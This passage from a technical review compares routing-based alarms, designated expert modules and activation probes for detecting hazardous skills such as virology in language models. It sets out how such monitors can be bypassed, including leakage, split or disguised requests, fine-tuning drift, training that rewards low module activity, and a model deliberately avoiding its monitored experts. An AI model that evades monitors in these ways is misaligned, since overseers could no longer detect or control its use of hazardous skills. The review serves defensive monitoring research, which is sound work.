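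Neither study describes matching its harmless prompts to the harmful ones by topic, so even the differences they found may partly reflect subject matter. *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful prompts with harmless rewrites on the same topic. Their routing differed by 0.10 on a measure where zero means identical routing, compared with about 0.23 for randomly paired prompts.

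RouteScan could still reach a high AUROC when most experts' loads differ little between harmful and harmless prompts, because its classifier combines many experts. Suppose one expert's average load differs by only 0.2 standard deviations. That expert alone would give an AUROC of about 0.56, barely better than chance, so it would make a poor alarm. If 100 experts each had a difference of that size and varied independently, the best linear combination would separate the groups by 0.2 × √100 = 2 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.92. Real loads are correlated, so 100 experts would usually give less separation than this.

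If routing follows topic, questions from the vaccine researcher and the attacker will probably pass through many of the same experts. That suits an alarm for skill use, but it makes routing a poor basis for detecting misuse. A detector trained to find harmful intent has to rely on any small differences in routing between questions on the same topic, and it may learn to detect the topic instead if topic and intent are correlated in the training data.

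An operator could therefore reuse RouteScan's method with different labels. The positive examples would be all kinds of virology prompts, including questions from vaccine laboratories, and the negative examples would be ordinary text and other areas of biology. No one appears to have published this test. It would measure how well routing identifies a skill in a model whose experts have no assigned subjects. The resulting detector would be a probe on the routing pattern, because training would not have made the skill depend on the experts that the detector reads.

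Experts in ordinary models may also not follow subjects closely enough to serve as an alarm. Siddiky notes that the original Mixtral paper found that routing relates more to syntax than to subject area. Two randomly paired prompts differ in wording and grammar as well as topic, so a large difference in their routing does not show that any expert specializes in a subject. An expert that seems to respond to virology might be responding to long Latin nouns, in which case it would also respond to a gardening guide that gives plants' scientific names.

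RouteScan is also limited as an alarm for skill use because it reads only the prompt. It cannot distinguish answered requests from refused ones, and it misses any virology that first appears in the answer. An operator with access to the model could record the router's choices throughout the answer too. Even then, high activity in an expert may have different causes. Marbut and colleagues cite a suggestion from the SAFEx project that some experts help a model recognize harmful requests while others help it refuse them.

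### When fine-tuning changes the routing

A routing alarm also depends on the router behaving as it did when the operator calibrated the alarm. *SafeMoE* (ICLR 2026) reports that fine-tuning substantially changes how mixture-of-experts models route harmful prompts. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025), which describes the same method, found this change even when the fine-tuning data was harmless. A customer who fine-tunes a model on company documents could therefore make the alarm unreliable without meaning to.

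The proposed remedy adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

loss = fine-tuning loss + λ · routing gap

The routing gap measures how far the model's routing weights on harmful prompts have moved from those of the original safety-trained model, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In tests of fine-tuning attacks, the method reduced OLMoE's harmfulness score from 62.0 to 5.0. It kept performance on the fine-tuning task within 1% and added 2% overhead. The tests covered open models of 7 billion to 141 billion parameters.

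According to the conference paper, these models refuse harmful prompts because the router sends those prompts to safety-critical experts. This could still be consistent with the evidence that routing mainly follows topic, if the experts that handle a topic have also learned to refuse harmful requests about it. In that case, routing drift would weaken refusals by sending harmful requests to experts that had not learned to refuse them.

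For a virology alarm, the developer would probably have to apply the penalty to all virology text, so that the routing of vaccine questions is preserved too. This would help keep the alarm's threshold valid, but the general experts could still learn virology, so the developer would still need to repeat the ablation tests.

Drift may be less of a problem when the developer assigns a subject to an expert from the start. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, the router kept sending hazardous text to the chosen experts during later training. That result comes from a different method, though, and nobody has compared how much the two kinds of routing drift under the same fine-tuning.

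### Experts with assigned subjects

DEMix, from 2021, is an early example of a model whose experts have assigned subjects. A label on each training document determines which expert learns from it. When a label determines the expert, monitoring that choice gives an operator no new information, because the label already identifies the subject. Users' requests arrive without labels, so an alarm needs a router that has learned to recognize a subject such as virology without them. Watts and Sokol propose combining labelled experts like those in DEMix with a learned router that selects the top k experts.

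An expert's label can still be a poor guide to what its activity means. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, describe a method that is also called SafeMoE but is unrelated to the penalty on routing drift. They started with Mistral-7B, which has no experts of its own, and trained a LoRA adapter on unsafe answers in each of 18 categories of harm, such as cybercrime or drugs and weapons. They then froze these adapters and trained a router on 800 safe, informative answers. In every layer where the adapters apply, the router picks two of them for each token:

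h = Wx + w₁E₁(x) + w₂E₂(x)

Here W contains the original model's weights, E₁ and E₂ are the selected adapters, and w₁ and w₂ are the router's weights, which add up to one.

The aim was to use hazardous knowledge in safe answers. GPT-4o judged 91% of the answers safe, compared with 17% for the original Mistral-7B. Hashemzadeh and colleagues also trained adapters on refusals instead of unsafe answers. The model with these adapters refused almost everything, which suggests that knowledge in the unsafe adapters contributed to the informative answers.

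This design would make a very poor alarm. The router always has to pick two unsafe adapters, so the lamb recipe would pass through them too. Activity in an unsafe adapter also doesn't indicate an unsafe answer, because the model gave far more safe answers with these adapters than without them.

The choice of adapter also indicates the subject only roughly. Hashemzadeh and colleagues examined a variant that uses one adapter per token. The adapters for national security, sexual content and public order each handled more than 8% of tokens on average, compared with 5.6% for an even split, and the router often chose them for prompts from other categories. Hashemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data for these three overlapped more with other subjects. A virology expert trained on broad biology data could likewise activate on harmless questions.

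A router can serve as an alarm only if it has a harmless alternative and has been trained to use it on ordinary text. This router's training data consisted of 800 answers to harmful prompts from four categories, so it included no examples where the hazardous knowledge was unnecessary.

### A model designed for monitoring

Watts and Sokol's design does include a harmless alternative. They call it CoMMCo, for Commander and Modules for Monitorable Compartmentalization, and it processes each token in three stages:

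1. The commander is a stack of mixture-of-experts layers. Some of its experts have labels such as deception, long-term planning or evading detection, and the rest specialize however they like.
2. A second router then chooses one or more modules, each several layers deep. A generalist module handles most text, and specialist modules hold skills such as virology and offensive cybersecurity.
3. The interpreter, another set of shared layers, turns the result into the model's output. It may have labelled experts too.

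A monitor reads the routing at every stage. If the design works, a recipe goes through the generalist module and the virology module does not run. Watts and Sokol also suggest giving the model a small reward during training for skipping specialist modules it does not need, since this saves computation. The same reward could make those modules less active on ordinary text.

The commander is meant to preserve the model's general ability, for example when a task combines several subjects. Leakage also seems most likely there, because the commander processes every token and could learn virology itself. To counter this, Watts and Sokol would freeze the commander's weights on virology text, or penalize it when it predicts such text well without the virology module. Either measure may make the complete model worse at virology, as freezing the general weights did in GRAM.

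Developers would also have to change how they train the router. Mixture-of-experts training usually includes load balancing, a rule that spreads tokens fairly evenly over the experts so that none goes unused. Balancing the load across the modules would make the alarm useless. If the router chose one of eight modules for each token, each module would handle 12.5% of all tokens. If virology made up 0.25% of the data, as in the main GRAM experiment, at least 98% of the tokens in the virology module would be about something else. Watts and Sokol would therefore exempt hazardous experts and balance the load only among experts that share a label.

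The developer could force the router to follow the data's labels early in training, then let it route freely later. Watts and Sokol also consider forcing it at random intervals or throughout training. They would not force routing in the earliest and latest layers, since experts there often specialize in syntax. A virology expert in those layers that was trained only on virology data might not learn enough grammar to be useful.

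Developers would continue to enforce the separation during reinforcement learning. They would label each task by the skills it requires, and either update only the matching modules or limit how much the others can change. They should never penalise the model for triggering the monitor's alarm, since that could teach it to keep activity in the monitored experts low while continuing the same behaviour.

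### Combining a hazardous skill with strategic reasoning

The labelled experts in the commander are meant to recover some of the information about intent that a virology module cannot provide. Watts and Sokol expect the greatest danger when a model uses a hazardous skill as part of a long-term plan and tries to avoid detection. Their monitor would flag tasks in which a virology or cybersecurity module is active while the experts for deception, evasion or planning are more active than normal. It would also track theory of mind, or reasoning about what other people know and want. The operator could then switch off the hazardous module, block the model's access to tools, or send the case to a reviewer.

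This combination seems better suited to catching a model that pursues its own plan than a person who misuses the model. The would-be attacker asking about viruses may already have a plan and need only technical answers. The model can provide those without deceiving anyone, so the virology module would be active but the strategic experts might not be.

Some legitimate work would also produce this combination. A security team testing a company's defences with its permission may ask a model to plan a break-in and avoid detection. A long vaccine trial requires planning, although probably not deception. The signal would be more informative when neither part belongs to the task, for example if a model asked to tidy a customer database began to use both its cybersecurity module and its deception experts.

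Strategic reasoning is also harder to assign to an expert than virology. Developers can find virology in journal archives, but deception appears in novels, news reports, card games and history books. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that this kind of reasoning is difficult to isolate fully. They add that deception experts might be active for innocent reasons, such as when the model is checking whether something it read online is true, so the monitor would have to learn what normal activity looks like before it could recognize an unusual combination of active experts.

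The number of modules that can run on each token also matters. If the router can choose only one, its choice is easy to interpret, but the model may be worse at tasks that need several skills at once. A virology module and a deception module could then never be active on the same token, so the monitor would have to look for both over the whole task. If modules can exchange information freely, the model may be more capable, but a hazardous module could contribute a little to almost every token. Watts and Sokol suggest making the router less likely to choose a hazardous module in one layer if it did not choose that module in the previous layer.

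### The five proposed experiments

Watts and Sokol had not run any experiments on this design when their paper appeared in November 2026. They propose five:

| Question | Experiment | Result that would support the design |
|---|---|---|
| Does module activity reveal the use of a skill when the model writes no chain of thought? | Train a small modular model on synthetic tasks and compare the monitor with one that sees only the output | The module monitor catches clearly more uses, with a tolerable number of false alarms |
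| Does the skill depend on the module? | Ablate the specialist module | The specialist skill gets worse and other skills survive |
| How much capability does the design cost? | Compare it with a standard mixture-of-experts model of similar cost | The gap is small, ideally below 10% |
| Does localization survive pressure to avoid the module? | Fine-tune the model with a penalty for routing to the labelled expert | The skill gets worse instead of moving elsewhere |
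| Can developers convert an existing model cheaply? | Copy part of a small open model, train the copy as a specialist, merge it back in, and repeat the other experiments | The same results hold |

They expect the second experiment, like the first, to succeed under at least some setups, and the third to show a moderate loss of capability. In the fourth, they predict that the skill will get worse rather than move if the developer trained the model this way from the start, but they are less confident about converted models. They say the idea may not be worth pursuing if the signal is not useful even when training freezes all the shared weights and keeps the specialist modules separate.

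The first experiment could succeed too easily if its synthetic tasks have sharp boundaries, such as one kind of arithmetic for the specialist module and another for the generalist. It should therefore include harmless tasks that share vocabulary and methods with the monitored skill, as ordinary biology does with virology.

The penalty in the third experiment may also be higher than Watts and Sokol expect. They cite a penalty of about 6% for SGTM, but that figure is for general knowledge after ablation. SGTM's penalty on biology with the module on was much higher, so the comparison should report performance on the specialist skill separately from the average over all tasks.

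None of the five experiments tests the combination of a hazardous skill with strategic reasoning, although Watts and Sokol consider it the most important signal. As a first test, researchers could train a small model on tasks that need the specialist skill, deception, both or neither. They could then check whether each labelled group of experts activates only for its own part of a task. Some of the tasks that need both should be harmless, such as an authorized security test, to show how often the combined alarm goes off for legitimate users.

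## Choosing between module activity and a trained probe

A developer who wants an alarm for virology could train a designated module, but a probe can do a similar job on an existing model. Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For monitoring, a module is worth training only if its activity offers something a probe doesn't. Nobody has compared the two directly, so the case for the module rests on arguments about how each one works and on measurements of probes.

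### How developers build a probe

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and training has set w to (1.5, −1) and b to −1. A virology question with activations (2, 1) gives a total of 1 and a score of 0.73. A recipe with activations (0.5, 1) gives −1.25 and a score of 0.22. A threshold of 0.5 separates them. Training the probe doesn't change the model, so the model's answers are the same with or without it.

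Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cybersecurity experts labelled short attack requests and harmless questions that resemble them, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The training data also included ordinary traffic and synthetic conversations that turn malicious over several messages. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data, and used the same validation data to set the threshold.

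The table compares a linear probe that averages over tokens, the probe selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to judge the request.

| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
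| Attacks over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe did about as well as the language model on short attacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did much worse on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, a style missing from the probe's training data.

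Other designs use more computation to prepare the probe's input. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared three designs on a version of GPT-4o. The first reads the activations at the last token of a passage. The second, called prompted probing, appends a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and reads the activations at the end of the question. The third uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

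Prompted probing did best when labelled examples were scarce. With enough examples, all three probing methods could beat asking the model directly. Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English text or single messages and tested them on other languages or whole conversations. Prompted probes matched or beat the plain ones in all four comparisons, while the autoencoder probes did worse than the plain ones in two. These results are AUROC values, not detection rates at a practical threshold.

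### Whether the signal is part of the computation

The first argument for module activity is that the module helps produce the answer, whereas a probe may respond to something that only tends to accompany hazardous requests. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that probes do this. Probes trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but the same kind of probe caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two unfamiliar collections.

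To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts with the same grammar but harmless content. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognized only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When the researchers then paraphrased the harmless versions, which also changed the sentence pattern, the probes recognized 83% to 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that contained alarming words. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original test.

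Each of these probes was trained on one harmful collection and one harmless one, so it could easily learn to separate them by a consistent difference in format instead of by harmfulness. Kramár and colleagues trained on harmless questions that resemble attacks, and their selected probe flagged far fewer of them.

A module can learn the same kind of shortcut, such as responding to the format of the journal articles it trained on. Roland and colleagues put general scientific papers in the ordinary training data partly to keep formatting from distorting their measurements. But nobody has checked whether their virology module is active on a formatted article about an unrelated subject, such as medieval trade, and an ablation test would not show this.

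### Which labels each method needs

Watts and Sokol object that probes need labelled examples of misbehaviour and will probably struggle with risks nobody anticipated. A virology module needs only text labelled by subject, so it could respond to an attack method its developer had never imagined, as long as the method involved virology.

Like the module, a probe can use subject labels. A developer could train one to separate virology papers from other text without any examples of misuse, and it would detect skill use just as the module does. Neither method then needs misuse labels, because both detect the skill instead of the misuse. The module needs far more labelled text, about 40 million tokens per subject in the main GRAM experiment, compared with 2,610 hand-labelled passages in the moderation data that Tillman and Mossing used. Labelling text by archive makes the larger amount practical,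 but the developer has to do it before pretraining.

The need for examples of misuse may also be less of an obstacle than Watts and Sokol suggest. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives available. Using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest answers. Adding spam examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many synthetic examples made the probes worse. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that the same methods may fail on new and complex kinds of misbehaviour.

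### Unfamiliar inputs

The results on stories and unseen collections suggest that unfamiliar wording is the main weakness of probes, though how serious it is depends heavily on the training data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested probes on three open models and 13 collections of prompts, leaving the test collection out of each probe's training. Adding a short instruction to classify the request, and then reading the activations, raised AUROC by up to about 4 points out of 100 on average. For Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench, one of the collections, it rose from 81 to 91.

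The instruction improved ranking about as much with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement came from asking the model to classify at all. The real labels helped only at strict thresholds. David and Fomin describe their recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) as similar to the 43% that an earlier study found for probes on unfamiliar data at a 1% false-positive rate.

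Some probes transfer much better. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested probes that detect whether an AI agent has encountered malicious instructions hidden in outside content. Probes trained only on English transferred well to Chinese, and vice versa. Larger training sets narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar tests.

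No comparable figures exist for module activity, but there is reason to expect it to do better, because when the module fails to activate, the model tends to lose the skill too. Suppose the module and the probe were both trained on English, and someone asks a virology question in Finnish. If the probe misses the question, the model may still give an excellent answer, because the probe plays no part in writing it. If the module stays inactive, the model has to answer without it, and will answer badly if the skill is well localized in the module.

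This protects only against missed uses. An unfamiliar but harmless request could still activate the module, perhaps because it contains Latin names or looks like a laboratory protocol, and the training described so far doesn't prevent this. The protection also doesn't cover any part of the skill that has leaked.

### Switching the skill off

When an alarm goes off, an operator with a designated module can disable that module and let the user continue the conversation with a working general assistant that knows less virology. Watts and Sokol contrast this with shutting the whole model down or handing flagged conversations to a weaker model, as happens with Anthropic's Claude Fable. The operator would also have to reprocess the earlier conversation with the module off, to remove any virology the module had already supplied.

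A probe offers no equivalent switch. In principle, a developer could try to stop the behaviour by subtracting the pattern a probe detects from the model's activations. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which concerns probes for false statements that models make up, notes that there is little evidence that this works. Researchers usually test detection and correction separately, often on different models.

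However, an operator can use the off switch without monitoring module activity, since a probe could raise the alarm and a program could then disable the module. The off switch is therefore a reason to train a module, but only a weak reason to use its activity as the alarm signal.

### A module score is also a probe

A more basic objection to the claimed advantages is that the module score at each layer is itself a probe, with weights that came from pretraining. GRAM's virology module and the general MLP compute their outputs from the same input activations, and the output share compares the sizes of those outputs. The score is therefore a fixed formula applied to the layer's input activations.

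Module activity may not be a very good probe. It is computed from the hidden state h, so it can't reveal anything about the request that h doesn't already contain. A sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data could learn the same formula, or a better one. Averaging the score over layers doesn't change this, since a probe can also read many layers. The linear probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4 reads all of them. A probe is also trained specifically to separate virology from recipes, whereas the size of the module's output is a by-product of pretraining it to predict text.

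A well-trained probe should usually separate two sets of requests better than module activity does on data like the probe's training data, so the objection seems right if separation is all that matters. The two methods differ in how the developer trained the network. Deleting a well-localized module removes most of the model's virology skill, whereas deleting a probe removes none of it. By the silent-module argument, the ablated model's score therefore limits how much skill anyone can use while the module is silent. A low probe score sets no such limit, because the model may be able to do virology with activations that the probe scores as harmless.

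This reply holds only to the extent that the skill is localized in the module. For leaked skill, such as the 36% in the earlier example, module activity is only a correlate, and it may be a worse one than a trained probe would find. If the whole skill leaked, the module score would be equivalent to a probe that was never trained to detect it.

A developer could look for a similar limit on a probe by removing the probe's direction from the activations and retesting the skill. In an ordinary model, much of the skill would probably remain, because nothing in training forces virology to depend on one direction.

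### Practical reasons to prefer probes

A developer can train a probe on an existing model without labeling a pretraining corpus, adding modules or accepting the loss of capability that localization can cause. A developer who discovers a new kind of attack can add examples and train a new probe, probably within hours, while the model stays in service. Training a probe also takes so little compute that a program can test thousands of designs, which nobody could do with pretraining runs. In one search, Kramár and colleagues had a program generate and evaluate about 2,500 probe designs, which closed roughly half the gap in test error between their starting design and the best possible probe.

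However, training probes on long inputs took Kramár and colleagues 22 times the computing resources, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens no longer fitted in the chips' memory. They got similar accuracy by training probes on short prompts and combining the token scores differently.

A probe can also be trained to detect intent, which matters most when legitimate specialists greatly outnumber attackers. The selected Gemini probe caught 91% of short attacks while flagging about 7% of harmless cybersecurity questions. A cybersecurity module would probably be active on most of the attacks and most of the harmless questions. A probe trained to detect intent can still respond partly to the subject. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers they compared it with.

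Both kinds of alarm need maintenance when the model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probes or thresholds. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which measures how reliably harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, never moved by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed these changes.

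A probe is easy to repair after a model update if its scores still rank hazardous prompts above harmless ones. Shire and Kim scored a stored set of harmless prompts on the updated model and chose a new threshold, which brought the false-positive rate back to about 1% without any new labels. An operator could recalibrate a module alarm in the same way, but no threshold would make up for an update that caused more of the skill to leak outside the module. Training a new probe on the updated model would be much easier for the developer than moving the skill back into its module.

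### Training a probe on the module

The two methods can also work together. A developer could train a probe that reads only the module's activations:

score = σ(w · u + b)

The probe would be trained on u, the list of activations inside the virology module. The module's total activity gives a heated discussion of vaccine policy and a laboratory protocol the same score if both produce outputs of the same size, but the probe could learn to tell them apart by which neurons are active. It could also learn to ignore neurons that are active on all text or that respond to the format of a journal article. Because the module is much smaller than the general MLP, the probe would have fewer inputs than one trained on the MLP, which might help when labelled examples are scarce.

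Training a probe on the module's activations has two drawbacks. A module that learned to predict virology papers is unlikely to represent who is asking or why, so a probe for intent may need the model's general activations too. The probe would also weaken the guarantee that the module provides, because some patterns of module activity could support hazardous work but get a low probe score. The ablated model's performance sets no limit on what the full model can do when those patterns occur.

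An operator could keep the guarantee by using the scores in sequence. Module activity above the threshold would always create a record, and the probe's score would determine how urgently someone should review it. Watts and Sokol also suggest using the routing signals to help train other monitors, including probes. The module would then provide labels for a probe that reads the rest of the network. That probe might learn to recognize some uses of leaked virology that barely activate the module, though it could also learn the module's mistakes.

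### The missing comparison

Even if module activity beat an output-only monitor in Watts and Sokol's proposed experiment, a probe on the same model might perform just as well. Comparing module activity with a probe requires testing both on the same skill in the same model.

Lisp would be a good first skill. It is harmless, Roland and colleagues have already trained a module for it, and a program can check the model's answers by running the code. The model would have to be large enough to write working Lisp. The experiment would compare four detectors:

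- module activity, such as the output share
- a probe on the general activations
- a probe on the module's activations
- a classifier that only counts words, to show how much vocabulary alone reveals

All four should use the same labelled examples of Lisp use and the same validation data. If the researchers pick the best of 100 probes, they should be free to pick the best of several measures of module activity too. They should also probe an ordinary model trained on the same text, in case confining the skill to a module makes it easier or harder for a probe to find.

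Comparing the detectors' recall is fair only when their false-positive rates are equal. In the Gemini results, one linear probe missed only 5% of attacks spread over several messages, while the selected probe missed 26%. But the linear probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-message cybersecurity conversations, compared with 11% for the selected probe. Recall alone would make the less usable detector look better. In the Lisp experiment, the researchers could set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a common pool of harmless requests, then repeat the comparison at 0.1%.

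The test requests should differ in kind from the training data. Researchers could hold out whole styles of request one at a time, as David and Fomin held out whole collections. These styles might include questions that describe a Lisp program without naming the language, questions in Finnish, tasks buried in long conversations and tasks disguised as stories. The harmless requests should come in the same styles and include close neighbours, such as Python problems and questions about speech therapy for a lisp. Since unfamiliar text can shift the scores, researchers should report both the false-positive rate at the original threshold and the recall after resetting it.

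The main outcome would be recall on requests that the complete model answers correctly. The researchers should report it separately for requests the ablated model gets wrong and requests it also gets right. If module activity works better than the probe on unfamiliar inputs, it should have higher recall in the first group, where the answer depends on the module. The probe may do better in the second group, because leaked knowledge is enough to answer those requests. With 300 requests in a group, a recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the experiment could detect a large advantage but not a small one.

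If the probe on the general activations matched module activity on every style, better detection would no longer be a reason to train a module, but the limit on undetected skill and the off switch would still be reasons. Until someone runs the experiment, the choice depends mainly on whether the developer can still change the model's training and on the results of the ablation and activity tests.

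| Condition | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model already exists | Probe | It needs no new pretraining |
| The alarm must separate attackers from legitimate specialists | Probe for intent | The module responds to both |
| The ablated model has little of the skill, and the module is quiet on ordinary text | Module activity | A silent module limits what the model can do |
| The ablated model keeps much of the skill | Probe on the general activations | The module misses leaked knowledge |
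| The skill is well localized, and examples of misuse are available | Module activity, then a probe | The module detects the skill and the probe ranks the alarms |

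## How the skill can be used without raising the alarm

Ablation tests put a ceiling on how much of a hazardous skill can go undetected. They do not show what would keep the module quiet while someone uses the skill, and each possible cause needs a different remedy. Retraining a leaky module, for example, does nothing about an attacker who spreads a task over many accounts. Each cause of bypass breaks a different assumption behind the alarm:

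| Cause of bypass | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| Leakage, or a module too small for the skill | The module holds the skill |
| Harmless skills in combination | The hazardous result requires the named skill |
| Knowledge from a prompt or the internet | The knowledge comes from the model's own weights |
| A task split into parts | One request contains enough of the task to set off the alarm |
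| A disguised request | The module responds to the skill in every form |
| Changed weights | The model in use is the one the developer tested |
| Training that rewards low activity | Training leaves the signal intact |
| Deliberate avoidance by the model | The model does not control its own module activity |

The first three can happen without anyone trying to evade the alarm.

### Skill that sits outside the module

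Leakage is probably the most common cause, because the general weights learn virology from any text that the labels miss. Labels on whole documents miss a lot of this text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents. For example, the general weights might learn a few facts from a history of vaccination or a news report on an outbreak. The same paper notes that researchers could get basic French from an early language model whose training data seemed to contain none.

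Developers also deliberately accept some leakage, because a model is more capable when its general weights learn from specialist text. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the general weights learned from the topics to be removed, then fine-tuned the ablated models on those topics. The compute ratio after fine-tuning was 0.78 when the general weights never learned from those topics and 0.97 when they always did. In the second case, a short round of fine-tuning restored nearly everything the module had contributed.

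A module that is too small can also cause leakage, but only if the general weights are free to learn from labelled virology text, because they are then trained on the errors the module leaves behind. If the general weights are frozen on that text, the model never learns whatever doesn't fit in the module.

There is little evidence on how large a module should be. Shilov and colleagues kept the Spanish module at one attention head and 64 neurons per layer while the rest of the model grew, and leakage still fell. That may not hold for virology, which is much more complex than children's stories in Spanish. Roland and colleagues made each module a tenth as wide as an ordinary MLP in their main experiment, and only 1.25% as wide when they hid half the labels. They also changed the size of the model between those experiments, so the results don't isolate the effect of module size.

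A module can also learn too little even when it is large enough. Training programs usually add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. Roland and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in a 200-million-parameter GRAM model, and they suspect that the simpler way let general text dilute the modules' updates.

| How the program combined gradients | Specialist score, module on | Specialist score, module off |
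|---|---|---|
| Simpler method | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Separate gradients for each module | 1.11 | 0.69 |

With the simpler method, the modules contributed very little, so they would have made poor alarms. A developer who tested only the ablated models would have seen almost no difference between the two methods. These figures come from one training run per method. An ordinary model also scored worse with the simpler method (0.76), so dilution may not explain the whole drop.

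Leakage shows up in testing as a high score for the ablated or capped model. In deployment, an operator could send virology questions with known answers to the live system and look for correct answers given while the module's activity is below the threshold. More precise labels and more freezing of the general weights should reduce leakage.

The type of module may also matter. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters confined behaviour less well than separate groups of MLP neurons. Two adapters attached to the same weights add up to a single change, so text that trains both tends to push them in the same direction. Roland and colleagues saw hardly any difference between the two types in pretraining, perhaps because GRAM seldom trains two modules on the same batch.

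### Harmless skills that add up to a hazardous one

A model may be able to reach a hazardous result from general knowledge without using the virology module. *UnUnlearning* (2024) makes this argument about removing knowledge from models. A model that has never seen a text about bombs may still know everything required to build a bomb, and no removal method can do better than never having trained on the text. The paper adds that it is hard to foresee what a model could infer from harmless knowledge, because that depends on how the pieces combine.

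Watts and Sokol call this a real concern for their design and give the example of combining general chemistry with planning. They still expect a model to use its virology module in practice, because they think avoiding it would be much harder. The model would have to become highly competent at combining harmless skills related to virology without ever processing the subject in a way that makes the router select the module.

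Confining a hazardous skill to one module seems plausible for virology, which has its own facts and vocabulary, but less so for offensive cybersecurity, where many steps are ordinary programming or system administration. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered hazardous biology out of training data, found a similar divide. Filtering seemed to give lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge, but not against toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. The paper suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. If so, a module should also hold specialist facts better than it holds a skill that a model could assemble from all kinds of text.

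This problem shows up when an ablated model fails the specialist questions but completes a whole hazardous task. Widening the module to include chemistry or programming would catch more of these cases but cause many more false alarms. A second monitor that checks the model's actions, such as the commands it runs, would probably be more useful.

### Knowledge from outside the model

Someone can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as data filtering is, but they are discussing a model whose module has been removed. A monitored model still has its module, so the supplied text should usually set off the alarm.

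The risk is greater when the material is new to the module. The general weights might be able to follow a good explanation of a hazardous technique that was discovered after training or that comes from a field without a module. The module would then contribute little, and the model would still give a competent answer.

The question under the GRAM post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues was about models that keep learning after deployment and work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply discussed only learning from text in the prompt, so it left both harder cases open. When a model works something out for itself, there is no supplied text to check. A model that keeps learning could store new virology in its general weights, unless the developer routes those updates as it did during pretraining. Absorption might draw some of the new knowledge into the module, but there is no published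 test of this.

An AI agent with internet access could look up the hazardous knowledge. Watts and Sokol think that monitoring its tool calls (its requests to search engines and other programs) would probably catch this, and they note that language models can struggle to learn while working on a task. That difficulty offers less protection as models improve. An agent could also pass the virology work to another model and use the answer, so the skill would never run in the monitored network.

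An operator could watch for agents that retrieve a lot of technical material and then produce specialist work with little module activity. Logging tool calls and running the alarm on retrieved text would help, as would retraining the module when a field changes.

### Split and disguised tasks

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a decomposition attack as one in which a user splits a harmful aim into several requests, so that the answers together are enough to achieve the aim but no single answer is. A monitor that checks each request separately for harmful intent may find nothing, because each request is harmless on its own.

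Splitting a task into separate requests doesn't hide a skill in the same way. If five of six requests are about virology, the module should be active on all five, and the alarm should go off. Splitting mainly defeats the check for misuse that follows the alarm, because the reviewer sees five ordinary specialist questions among thousands from legitimate researchers.

The alarm can fail if each request contains only a little virology. In the earlier example, the running sum had a limit of 3. If ten requests each end with a sum of 2, none of them sets off the alarm, although the total is 20. The operator could carry each account's sum over between requests. But a biology teacher who asks a few questions every day would also reach the limit eventually, so the operator would need a separate allowance for long periods. An attacker with several accounts could still keep each account's total low.

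An alarm on a series of requests also has to go off in time. For AI agents, the benchmark defines a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes with the first tool call at or after its commitment to the overall aim. An alarm after that can help investigators but can't prevent the act.

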